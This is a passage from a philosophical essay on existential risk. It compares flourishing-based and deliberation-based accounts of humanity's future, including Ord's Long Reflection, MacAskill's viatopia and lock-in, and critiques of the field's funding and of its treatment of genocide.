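S. J. Beard, the Cambridge philosopher who co-wrote the history of the field with Torres, uses "existential hope" in a more human sense. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) summarises Beard's version as the possibility that we are the first species on Earth able both to contemplate its own annihilation and to shape its future to avoid it. In *Existential Hope* (2025), Beard wants people to overcome their sense of individual powerlessness and look together for meaning, safety and flourishing.

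According to Stephen Cherry's *Book review* (2025) in the Church Times, the hope is meant to come from courage to face the problems, curiosity to understand them and enough compassion to want to solve them with others. None of this requires optimism about the odds. The book ends with Desmond Tutu's account of ubuntu, a southern African idea that emphasises belonging, community and relationships. Beard also argues that the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already dehumanising its most vulnerable members. On Cherry's reading, we should worry most about losing our humaneness, which could happen even if *Homo sapiens* survives.

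This account of flourishing doesn't depend on adding up well-being across a population or on pursuing transhumanist goals. Courage and compassion are good qualities whether or not trillions more people are ever born, and people can have them without leaving Earth or redesigning their bodies. Beard (2023) expressed a similar view earlier, in the *Afterword* to a collection on global risk, which welcomed research that takes global injustice as seriously as utilitarian efficiency.

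Beard is also wary of ideal end states, and one chapter of the book is titled "Utopia is a Dangerous Place". In a Foresight Institute interview, *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*, Beard discusses why it may be safer to improve the world one generation at a time than to aim for "happy ever after", and why people can rely on their own sense of the right thing to do. MacAskill shares some of this caution, since he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. He would aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low and society can still find its way to a near-best future. But MacAskill wants to keep the best futures within reach, whereas Beard sees the next generation's improvement as worth having in itself.

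Improving things a generation at a time works well if mistakes are visible and later generations can correct them, but existential risks can violate both conditions. A decision that permanently hands power to one group may look like an improvement to the people who make it, and their grandchildren may be unable to reverse it. People acting on their own moral sense also disagree. Ubuntu may give us reason to listen to those who disagree with us, but it doesn't determine how a government should divide spending between pandemics and clean water.

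### Whether flourishing can identify a risk

A list like Nussbaum's is specific enough to identify some existential catastrophes. An event that would permanently leave most people with no control over their lives qualifies, and we can say so without first estimating the value of the galaxy. The list is much less useful for ranking risks, because it gives no way to compare a 2% chance of permanent tyranny with a 1% chance of extinction, and Nussbaum would resist reducing the two to a common measure.

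MacAskill's Flourishing has the opposite strengths. It fits easily into a ranking, but it can't be used to identify a risk without a theory of value. In his examples, if society treats digital minds as property, they may live far worse lives than they could have. If it gives them full voting rights, they may soon outnumber human beings and take control, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks specifically human values matter. Either policy could lose most of the value of the future, depending on which theory is true. Forethought proposes paying attention to any "grand challenge", a decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. This can help researchers find where the stakes may be high, but they still need an account of what is good to know which outcome to work for.

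### Animals and digital minds

*Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity does not exclude other animals or the environment. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further. They think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries.

Nussbaum's list mentions other species only as part of a good human life, but in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she extends the approach to animals themselves. She argues that each creature should be able to live the life characteristic of its kind, so a hen needs room to move and other hens for company. The approach applies well to farmed animals but less easily to wild ones, because a lion living its characteristic life kills gazelles and so prevents them from living theirs.

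An approach based on human flourishing has even more trouble with digital minds. A hen's way of life gives us a standard for judging how its owner treats it, but an artificial mind may have no way of life except the one its maker chose. If the maker designed it to enjoy obedience, it meets the standard by obeying. Defenders of the approach could say that any being able to reason should have the chance to plan its own life. That seems plausible, but a standard based on reason in general applies to all reasoning beings, so it is no longer an account of specifically human flourishing.

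### Adding it up

If we measure how well each person lives and add the results over everyone who will ever exist, we return to long-term value. Flourishing is a richer good than pleasure, but Bostrom's argument already allowed for that. A second planet of flourishing people then counts for as much as the first, and the quiet world still falls almost infinitely short of what was possible. MacAskill's Flourishing often works like this in practice, because he and Moorhouse think the most plausible views of value make scale matter enormously.

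Someone who wants to stop short of this could count only the people who fall below Nussbaum's minimum levels. Suppose one world has ten billion people who all reach those levels, and another has thirty billion who reach them and one billion who do not. The sum may well be higher in the larger world, but the smaller world is better if we count only people below the minimum. An empty world also has nobody below the minimum. Unless lives above it count for something, the best way to keep people from falling below it is to have no people, which is the same conclusion the procreation asymmetry led to.

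If good lives do count, we have to decide how much each additional one adds. If each adds as much as the last, the total grows with the population, and we are back to long-term value. If each adds less, so that the total approaches a limit, we face the problems of bounded value. A defender of flourishing can instead refuse to put a number on it, and say that humanity should continue and that whoever lives should live well. This seems to me the most attractive version. Under it, the quiet world is still a success and permanent tyranny is still a catastrophe. But the claim that humanity should continue needs a separate justification, perhaps what the living need or the worth of humanity in itself.

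## Deliberation as the foundation

Sen refused to fix a list of capabilities because he wanted people to work one out together and revise it as they learned. An account of existential risk can apply the same reasoning. Even if we don't know which future would be best, we can protect humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it finds. On this account, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys that ability. This account grew out of a theory about what is good for an individual.

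### What one person would choose

People often get what they want and regret it, so a person's good on the whole can't be whatever they want now. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered defining it as what they would now want if they foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and imagined each one vividly. Someone deciding whether to become a surgeon would then imagine the night shifts and the patients who die as vividly as the salary and the cures. Sidgwick thought this definition was incomplete, because a prediction about what a well-informed person would want doesn't tell us what they ought to want.

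The American philosopher John Rawls did without that extra element. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a person's good consists in carrying out a rational plan of life. A few simple principles rule out the bad plans, such as choosing effective means to our ends and preferring a plan that achieves everything another does and more. Several plans usually pass these tests, and the best of them is the one the person would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to live out each plan. Rawls called this standard deliberative rationality.

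Nobody ever fully meets the standard, so Rawls also gave advice for people who know less. They should stop deliberating once a better plan would no longer be worth the effort of finding it. Other things being equal, they should also avoid committing themselves until they have a clear view of the facts. This second piece of advice protects what economists call option value, the extra worth of leaving a choice open when we expect to learn something before we have to make it.

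The theory puts no limit on what a person may turn out to want. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If he would still choose this after full reflection, then counting grass is his good. An Aristotelian would say that something has gone wrong with him. The same disagreement would arise if a civilisation reflected for centuries and then decided to devote the galaxy to a similar pursuit.

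### From one person to humanity

Humanity has no single set of desires to reflect on. Rawls himself complained that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. For questions of justice, he instead asked which principles people would agree on if none of them knew their own talents, wealth, religion or generation, though a philosopher can still carry out this exercise alone.

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a practical discussion. Anyone able to speak may join, question any claim and say what they need, and nobody may use force to stop them. Habermas wanted people to actually hold such discussions as far as possible, because we are bad at guessing other people's interests and they can correct us.

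An account of humanity's future needs both real debate and an imagined ideal of reflection without deadlines or bullying. Nobody can find out what ideal reflection would conclude, so only real debate can provide an answer. But that answer may reflect who was loudest, so the ideal is needed as a standard for judging how well the debate is going.

Habermas also expected less from argument than many existential risk researchers do. He thought it could settle what is fair to everyone, but not what makes a life good, because people answer that partly from their own history and that of their community. A worldwide discussion of the best possible future would be about the kind of question on which he least expected agreement.

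### Keeping the ability to find out

Bostrom applied the idea to existential risk in his 2013 paper. He argued that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and unable even to imagine the best futures. If so, preserving and if possible improving humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it has great option value. He concluded that we should make sure there is a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely, which means preventing existential catastrophes.

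The argument depends on few assumptions about what is valuable. A utilitarian, a Thomist and a follower of Nussbaum could all accept that they may be wrong and that later generations may understand more. Bostrom's conclusion calls for both power and wisdom, but option value supports wisdom more strongly. Wisdom helps whatever the truth turns out to be, whereas greater power also enlarges the mistakes of people who have not become wiser.

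In the same paper, Bostrom gives sustainability a meaning that fits this aim. He thinks humanity may be like a rocket in mid-flight, which can't stay where it is and has to reach orbit or land. Throttling back to save fuel only delays the fall. He concludes that we should look for a sustainable path rather than try to preserve the present state.

Under the deliberative account, the billion quiet years without major new technology are a catastrophe only if people permanently lose the ability to find out what is worth doing and act on it. Nothing has gone wrong if each generation could develop new technology but decides against it after thinking it over. Daily life might look the same under a regime that forbids anyone to raise the question, but this would be a catastrophe from the day the ban became permanent. The happiness machines, which feel bliss and never grow, are a catastrophe for the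 same reason, unless people chose them after full reflection.

Extinction in which people live comfortably but stop having children is harder for a defender of deliberation to oppose. If everyone alive freely chose it after careful thought, she can't object to how they chose. She can only argue that people should consider every other question first, because this is the one decision nobody can ever revisit.

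### Ord's three stages

Ord turned option value into a three-stage plan for humanity. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he describes the first stage as reaching existential security, by which he means reducing present risks and setting up lasting safeguards. The second is the Long Reflection, a period, perhaps of centuries, in which people work out what to do with humanity's potential. The third is achieving that potential.

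Ord pictures a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with their own projects. He does not expect everyone to take up philosophy. The conversation would cover practical questions, such as how to govern other planets, how far people may alter their bodies, and whether humanity should aim for one shared future or let many different societies develop. Many societies might need a constitution to prevent war between them. He compares humanity today to a pluripotent seed, which could still grow into many things. He also thinks this may be a rare moment for choosing together, since people are in closer contact than ever before and could drift apart again once they settle other worlds.

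The case for taking so long is that our moral views may be wrong. *Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection of early statements of the idea, includes an interview in which MacAskill argues for it from moral uncertainty and the history of moral change. Past generations were sure of views that now seem monstrous, and our generation is probably making similar mistakes. If humanity is about to spread to the stars, it might be worth thinking for hundreds or thousands of years first to avoid taking those mistakes along.

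The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies permanently out of reach every year, but Ord puts the loss at only about one part in five billion. At that rate, ten thousand years of reflection would lose us two millionths of what we could otherwise reach. The expected loss from danger during those years is much larger. With a risk of one in a thousand per century, humanity would have a 9.5% chance of being destroyed before it finished reflecting. At one in a million per century, the chance falls to 0.01%. Ord puts security first for this reason, and his critics dispute this reasoning.

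### Viatopia

MacAskill's viatopia is a less specific proposal than the Long Reflection, which he treats as one version of it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is an intermediate state from which society can still reach the best futures. Society can aim for it without knowing which future is best, just as lost travellers can know that it helps to climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up.

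MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but most such ideals, from Plato's onwards, look dreadful to later readers. Other people prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this works badly when many huge problems arrive together. Someone who looks only at the next problem can't tell whether to speed up artificial intelligence to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

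To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows another idea from Rawls. Primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that it would help a society steer well to keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and hold debates in which better arguments win over time.

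His list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This is in tension with the rest of the list, because a society that makes its institutions for open debate hard to overturn has fixed at least one answer in advance, and later generations might find that those institutions work badly. Constitutions address the same problem by making amendment slow but possible. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and a viatopia would probably need a similar amendment rule.

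### Lock-in

Waiting is useful only if the choice will still be available later, and lock-in is the main threat to that. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This includes cases where rulers could change course but never will, which a definition requiring change to be impossible would miss.

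Sceptics point out that nothing in politics has lasted so far. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. He thinks technology could remove the forces that have kept history moving:

| What has upset the existing order | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Indefinite lifespans, or digital copies of a ruler |
| Children reject their parents' values | The power to design the preferences of new beings |
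| Officials reinterpret the law | AI systems that enforce a constitution, with stored originals to check them against |
| New inventions shift power | A point at which there is little left to invent |
| Rivals invade or compete | A single dominant power, or star systems that are easy to defend |

Several entries depend on technology that doesn't exist, and people who seize power also make mistakes. But a group wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty. Suppose the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The government then has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stayed at 10%, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving twenty periods. So the decisive moment may come long before anyone has the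 means to rule permanently.

Forethought judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. This is an opinion about unprecedented events, so it can't be tested against past cases. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two ways lock-in could happen. A lasting power might take over and prevent change, or competition in a stable world might gradually make the values that spread best the most common. In the second case nobody decides the outcome, so there is no decision to postpone or ruler to restrain.

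A small example shows what postponing a decision can be worth. Suppose governments must choose between two permanent rules for claiming other star systems. One leads to a future worth 1 and the other to a future worth nothing, but nobody knows which. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.5. If a century of inquiry would find the right rule nine times out of ten, waiting has an expected value of 0.9. Waiting would still be better if the chance of a catastrophe or a land grab ruining everything in the meantime were below 44%. The case for delay weakens quickly if inquiry is unlikely to teach us much. If it would find the right rule only six times out of ten, a 17% risk would cancel the benefit.

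### Measures that buy time

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to keep decisions open. The simplest is a reauthorisation clause, under which a law or institution lapses after a fixed period, perhaps twenty years, unless people renew it. The period could also be measured by the amount of computing done, because AI systems might do a great deal of thinking and acting in a single year. MacAskill thinks such clauses would suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights to give artificial minds.

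Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after nineteen years. He calculated from mortality tables that roughly half the adults alive at a given time would die within that period. Madison replied that a government which started afresh so often would lose people's respect and encourage factions, and that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations. A more modest precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought these into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

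Another proposal is a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. Negotiators could delay the ban until it became relevant, for example when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. New treaties could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system to claim territory. MacAskill thinks negotiators might easily accept such a clause today because they regard such travel as a remote prospect.

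Governments could also slow the development of AI, for instance by agreeing on how many chips or power stations to build each year. Each government would be tempted to cheat, but factories and power stations are hard to hide and governments would face the same choice every year, both of which make cooperation easier.

MacAskill expects many of his suggestions to be mistaken, and some to do harm. Much depends on what happens when a temporary measure expires. When a temporary constitution lapses, people get to choose again, but if a temporary ban on claiming star systems lapses because two governments can't agree to renew it, the result is a race to make claims that may be permanent. Such a ban should therefore stay in force until people agree on a replacement, although this gives a veto to anyone who prefers to keep the ban.

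### Whether safety can come before reflection

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that Ord's plan is circular. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's potential, and the Long Reflection is supposed to work out what that potential is. But the reflection begins only after we have reduced existential risk, so we would have to decide which risks to reduce, and when we have reduced them enough, before knowing what that potential is.

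Those who raise the circularity objection concede part of the answer to it. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid could remove many plausibly good futures at once. We don't need to know which future is best to see that an event would leave us with no good ones. The objection therefore fails for such events, and for anything that would permanently stop people from thinking freely or acting on their conclusions.

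The charge of circularity has more force against partial losses. Ord counts a permanent return to a life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why. A defender of deliberation could answer that foragers can argue about the good as well as anyone but can't do much about their conclusions. They could not deflect an asteroid or keep the biosphere alive as the sun brightens. Yet if the right conclusion were that people live best as foragers, they would already have what matters. Whether this collapse is a catastrophe therefore depends on what reflection would have found, so the argument is circular in this case.

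Another objection is that we can't reach safety without settling some of the questions that Ord wants to leave until later. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could remove existential risks before making any momentous decisions. The danger of nuclear war, for example, comes from politics, so ending it for good might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Stocker points out that whether to create such an order is the kind of question the Long Reflection would have to consider.

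Cremer and Kemp give further examples. Transhumanists see slower technological progress as a danger, while others see danger in faster progress. *The Precipice* supports research into making advanced AI safe, though it could have recommended a moratorium instead. Bostrom has suggested that some threats may call for surveillance of everyone, which some will find reassuring and others appalling. Even COVID-19, a much smaller crisis, set people who put liberty first against those who put health first.

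Preventing irreversible changes while people deliberate would also take a lot of power. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that could not practically be reversed. Preventing them for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and would deserve to be called world government. A defender can reply that most irreversible changes don't harm deliberation. When a language dies out, the loss is permanent, but people can still argue about how to live. The Long Reflection would have to prevent only the changes that end or corrupt deliberation, though someone would still need the authority to decide which changes those are.

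Together, these points mean the plan cannot work as a strict sequence. People will have to reflect while they are still in danger, and some of what they do to become safer will affect what they can choose later. The deliberative account can still help them choose between policies. If two policies reduce the risk of war equally, it supports the one that is easier to undo. It is less helpful when the only effective policy is permanent.

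Stocker also suspects that moral philosophy can't make progress without a real setting. The history of moral reform gives this some support. Forethought notes that much of the progress against discrimination came because the people who suffered from it protested, went on strike and built movements. A reflection that paused ordinary life would lose this source of correction, which is a good reason to prefer Ord's voluntary conversation among people who have other things to do.

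### Who reflects, and on whose behalf

Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are when Ord writes that we will have time to think once we have reached safety. Ord does say whom he has in mind, in a passage that MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*. He focuses on human beings because they are the only ones we know of who respond to moral reasons, and "humanity" would include any new kinds of moral agents we gave rise to.

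On this view, humanity is valuable for doing something that others might also do. In Forethought's essay on persistence, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space. Human extinction would then mostly change who does the deliberating, and he estimates the loss would be perhaps 75% smaller than if nobody took our place. Defenders of deliberation have to accept something like this discount if they care only that somebody keeps asking the question, but not if they think people have a right to answer it for themselves.

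Ord's definition still doesn't specify who takes part. A conversation open to anyone who wishes to join will attract people with time, education and strong opinions. Habermas's test requires the agreement of everyone affected, but here most of them are not yet alive. Ord has suggested seats in parliament for ombudspersons who would represent future generations, but they would have to guess what those generations want. Animals can't take part either, and future engineers could design digital minds that never complain about how we treat them.

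This limits what anyone may claim for the results. But it doesn't show that deliberation is the wrong foundation, since defenders of deliberation have good reason to take seriously the complaint that a debate left people out. Procedures such as citizens' assemblies might include more of the people now alive.

### Keeping options open is not neutral

Option value is appealing partly because it seems to take no side. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape until it sets. Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that MacAskill thinks we shouldn't impose our judgements on later generations, who may disagree with us and will probably understand more.

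But nobody wants to keep every option open. Ord wants to rule out permanent tyranny, and Cremer and Kemp reply that recognising a dystopia requires knowing what is morally valuable. They would prefer researchers to state their values openly, as Bostrom did with technological maturity, because readers can dispute those values. Values are harder to dispute when they are hidden in a neutral-sounding word such as "potential".

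Delay is also worse for some people than for others. Someone who expects to die before life-extending medicine arrives loses out from a long pause, while someone who hopes humanity never leaves the Earth loses nothing. A believer who thinks God has already revealed how people should live may see no reason to treat the matter as open for ten thousand years.

Rawls ran into a similar difficulty. He first presented primary goods as things any rational person would want, and later said they depend on a moral conception of people as free and equal citizens. MacAskill's goods for societies also depend on a moral view. Material abundance would not help a community that believed people live best with very little.

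So the claim to neutrality fails. Defenders of the position can still hold it without that claim, as long as they admit that they value people's freedom to think and change their minds, and are prepared to argue for that. This freedom is also valuable on most rival accounts. It is on Nussbaum's list, for instance, and a utilitarian needs it to correct mistakes about what makes people happy.

### Whether reflection converges

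Even if the reflection takes place and includes everyone it should, people might reach different conclusions. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith considers the view that what is good for us is whatever an ideally informed version of ourselves would want. He argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they may produce versions who want different things. To choose between them, we have to rely on our current values, which are the ones we hoped to improve.

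Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about humanity. Most people today want health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for nearly any purpose. This overlap may shrink as technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more exactly. People may also agree now only because they have reflected so little. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will be close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. If they wander at random, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after ten thousand steps they will be about a hundred times as far apart as after one.

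Reflection isn't a random walk if good arguments pull people towards the truth. There are some signs that they do. As countries industrialise, their people tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more, and even dictators now hold elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer less encouraging explanations. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, or liberal countries may have won the important wars. A change caused by pressure can also look like the result of persuasion. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the United States government was pressing the church to give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

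Even people who agreed on a whole moral theory might disagree about the future. Two classical utilitarians would still have to decide which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why everyone should reach the same answers. People would also differ about how to reflect, for example how much weight to give to intuition and how much to a theory's simplicity.

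This objection defeats the version of the position that defines a good future as "what humanity would choose", since that phrase may not refer to anything if reflection has many endpoints. We can still protect people's ability to reflect and then to live together with different answers. For example, people who wanted a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it hoped for. Such a bargain works badly when one group's utopia includes something another group can't tolerate anywhere, such as the suffering of animals. The groups would then have to argue about what is fair, the kind of question on which Habermas thought argument could achieve most.

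### Knowing what is good and doing something else

Some early readers of Forethought's work on convergence thought that even a world dictator would probably bring about an excellent future, because with unlimited time and superhuman advisers he would discover what was good and then do it. Forethought replies that he might discover what was good and not care. Or, if believing that something is good makes a person want to do it, he might protect the desires he has by arranging never to hear the arguments that would change his mind.

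Ordinary people do milder versions of this. Some don't like hearing about their duty to give to charity, and others accept the duty and give nothing. Few people buying their partner a birthday present would give the money to a stranger instead, even if they suspected that centuries of reflection would convince them they should. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could expect about $800 billion a year from their investments and give away about $50 billion, or 6% of it.

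In the example of the two rules for claiming star systems, suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that those in power will follow the inquiry's findings. Otherwise they choose for their own reasons and are right half the time. The expected value of waiting then falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Waiting is still better than choosing now, but the largest risk worth taking in order to wait falls from 44% to 17%.

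So deliberation is less valuable because people may ignore what they learn, but it isn't worthless. Defenders of the position should also protect more than books, universities and open debate, which would be of little use under a ruler who never had to listen. If many people hold power, those who care about the answer can refuse to go along with the rest, bargain with them or embarrass them. Protecting humanity's ability to deliberate therefore includes preventing any one group from taking permanent control, and this can't wait until the deliberation is over.

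## The objection that "flourishing" and "humanity" carry the values of the powerful

A debate about humanity's future is worth little if one group controls its outcome. Some critics think a small group already has too much influence over how researchers describe that future. When researchers write about "humanity" or its "flourishing", these critics suspect that they mean the hopes of rich, mostly Western people who expect to benefit from new technology. The objection combines three claims:

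- A wealthy and unrepresentative group pays for the research and carries it out.
- The field's concepts favour that group, because they leave other people out or rank them lower.
- Governments and companies can use the concepts to gain power, whatever the researchers intended.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Grant records can show who paid for a definition but not what it implies, and a government can use even a definition that treats everyone alike as an excuse to seize power.

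### Who pays for the research and who does it

The claim about money is the best documented. Cremer and Kemp list the main donors up to December 2021. By then Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophes. Not all of the AI money went to existential risk. Elon Musk's $10 million launched the Future of Life Institute, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most of the field is based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

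Cremer and Kemp have less evidence about the researchers themselves. Their only figures come from a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was between 30 and 33. Many people who study pandemics or nuclear war have nothing to do with that association. A 2020 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities is more relevant, though it covers effective altruists in general. About 70% of its respondents were men and about three quarters were white.

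They also point out that only 23.6% of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. But about 26% in that survey favoured ethics based on duties, and about 18% ethics based on virtue. A field that rested on either of those would also be unrepresentative of philosophers.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that transhumanists in the 1990s put people off with their open libertarianism and enthusiasm for technology. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the others to stress safety and fairness if they wanted public support. On her account, they then presented the same goals as a humanitarian mission, first to save lives and later to prevent existential risks, and this suited donors with investments in AI, biotechnology and cryptocurrency.

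Hughes's advice shows that at least one transhumanist thought about how to win people over, but not that the people who later warned about AI were insincere. Gleiberman explains the warnings as a form of inoculation, in which supporters of a project admit its dangers early to protect it from criticism. But if enthusiasm for a technology and warnings against it both count as serving its investors, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

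Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, an essay on MacAskill, gives a stronger example of the influence of money. In March 2022 MacAskill texted Musk to suggest that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, might help Musk buy Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and praised his dedication to the long-term future. FTX was financing a fund that MacAskill helped to run. The company collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Nothing in the messages suggests that MacAskill knew about the fraud, but they show how readily a philosopher can come to trust someone whose money his cause depends on.

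### Whether the origin of an idea matters

Cremer and Kemp accept that an idea can be unrepresentative and still be true. If anyone can check the steps of an argument, it doesn't matter who funded it. Thorstad found errors in the arithmetic of existential risk by redoing the calculations, and he would have found the same errors regardless of the authors' wealth.

An idea's origins matter more when we rely on what experts believe. Suppose an idea becomes popular among researchers nine times out of ten if it is true and three times out of ten if it is false. Its popularity then triples the odds that it is true. But if donors would make it popular nine times out of ten whether or not it is true, its popularity is not evidence for or against it. So the field's funding gives us a reason to discount its consensus, including any consensus about how likely AI is to destroy us, and to go back to the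 arguments.

Funding can also affect which arguments people make. Beard and Torres worry that researchers may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear of losing money. Cremer wrote in 2021 that some senior colleagues had urged her and Kemp not to publish their paper for this reason. But much of the criticism comes from inside the institutions that this money helped to build. Kemp, Beard and Tom Hobson, another critic, have all worked at the centre that Tallinn co-founded. Donors evidently have not silenced dissent there, although we can't know how many critics were never hired.

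Cremer and Kemp think a more varied field would also make better judgements. They cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a group of individually more able ones. The problem-solvers in the model search for answers in different ways, but they all agree on how good each answer is. The model therefore gives some support to using a mixed team to work out how a famine might spread. It can't be used to settle whether the quiet world without new technology would be a success, because people disagree about how good that world would be. The better reason to include more people in that debate is that they or their descendants will have to live with the result.

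### Genocide and the "great sea of life"

The claim about concepts starts from a grid in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, examines. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

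Genocide is thus classed as a local risk, in the same row as a recession. Bostrom's remark in the same paper that both world wars were "mere ripples" seems to confirm that he did not think genocide mattered very much.

The remark is less callous in context, because Bostrom was explaining why people are bad at dealing with existential risks. They learned to cope with wild animals, wars and epidemics by trial and error, which works only if somebody survives the errors. But the ranking is the same in context, since the Second World War killed roughly 80 million people, less than one part in a hundred million of the 10^16 lives he thinks may lie ahead. Beard and Torres, who are not transhumanists, borrow the phrase for the title of their history and open with the same comparison.

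The Second World War is also a poor example of a ripple. It led the United States to build the atomic bomb, and Bostrom himself calls the bomb's first test the first human-made existential risk. So a disaster that looks like a ripple by its death toll can have consequences that make it a turning point. Cremer and Kemp conclude more generally that nobody understands societies well enough to tell which disasters will change the long-run future. If they are right, even a strict longtermist should hesitate to treat a genocide as having only local effects.

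In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods (2021) blame the low ranking of genocide on the value Bostrom places on intelligence. They draw on the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that he wants to preserve this ability rather than a species. In her words, "it is this life that would count as extinction and not 'merely' as genocide". She thinks this way of valuing life puts more intelligent people above others, and posthumans above everyone.

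Bostrom's definition does not by itself carry the values of the powerful. He refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" so that the end of our species need not be a catastrophe if worthy successors take over. Genocide ranks below extinction, whoever the victims are, because it leaves other people alive.

But a concept that doesn't depend on who survives can still favour the powerful. Højme imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that there are just enough spacecraft to start a colony elsewhere. He expects most of the seats to go to people with money or connections, as places in government bunkers would have done during the Cold War. If the passengers went on to build a great civilisation, this would be an OK outcome under Maxipok, however they got their seats. Anyone who thinks the seats should be allocated by lottery needs a principle of fairness, which Maxipok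 doesn't contain.

A focus on long-term value can also rank lives more directly. In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovate more. In practice, the best charities can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, whereas American regulators will impose costs of about $10 million to save one in the United States. Saving the life in the rich country would have to do 2,000 times as much for the future to be the better use of money. But this comparison favors the poor only because their lives are cheaper to save, and most people would want to give a different reason for saving them.

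Some critics have gone further and called Beckstead a white supremacist. In *Is existential risk a useless category?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one commenter objects that this accusation rests on "extremely shaky argumentation". That is fair, because Beckstead's reason concerns economic output and would apply to people of any race. The label also shifts the dispute from what he wrote to his character. Critics would do better to reject the calculation itself, on the grounds that productivity should have no bearing on whose life we save.

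### Whose world is ending

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, in *Worlding Beyond 'the' 'End' of 'the World'* (2020), argue that people who predict the end of the world usually mean the world that white Westerners built and control. Indigenous and Black communities have already lived through the destruction of their worlds, and many have ideas about the future that those making the predictions ignore.

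The conquest of the Americas is the clearest case. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million Indigenous people had died by 1600, mostly from diseases that Europeans brought. This was around a tenth of the world's population, enough to meet a common definition of a global catastrophe. Whole peoples disappeared, along with their languages and religions.

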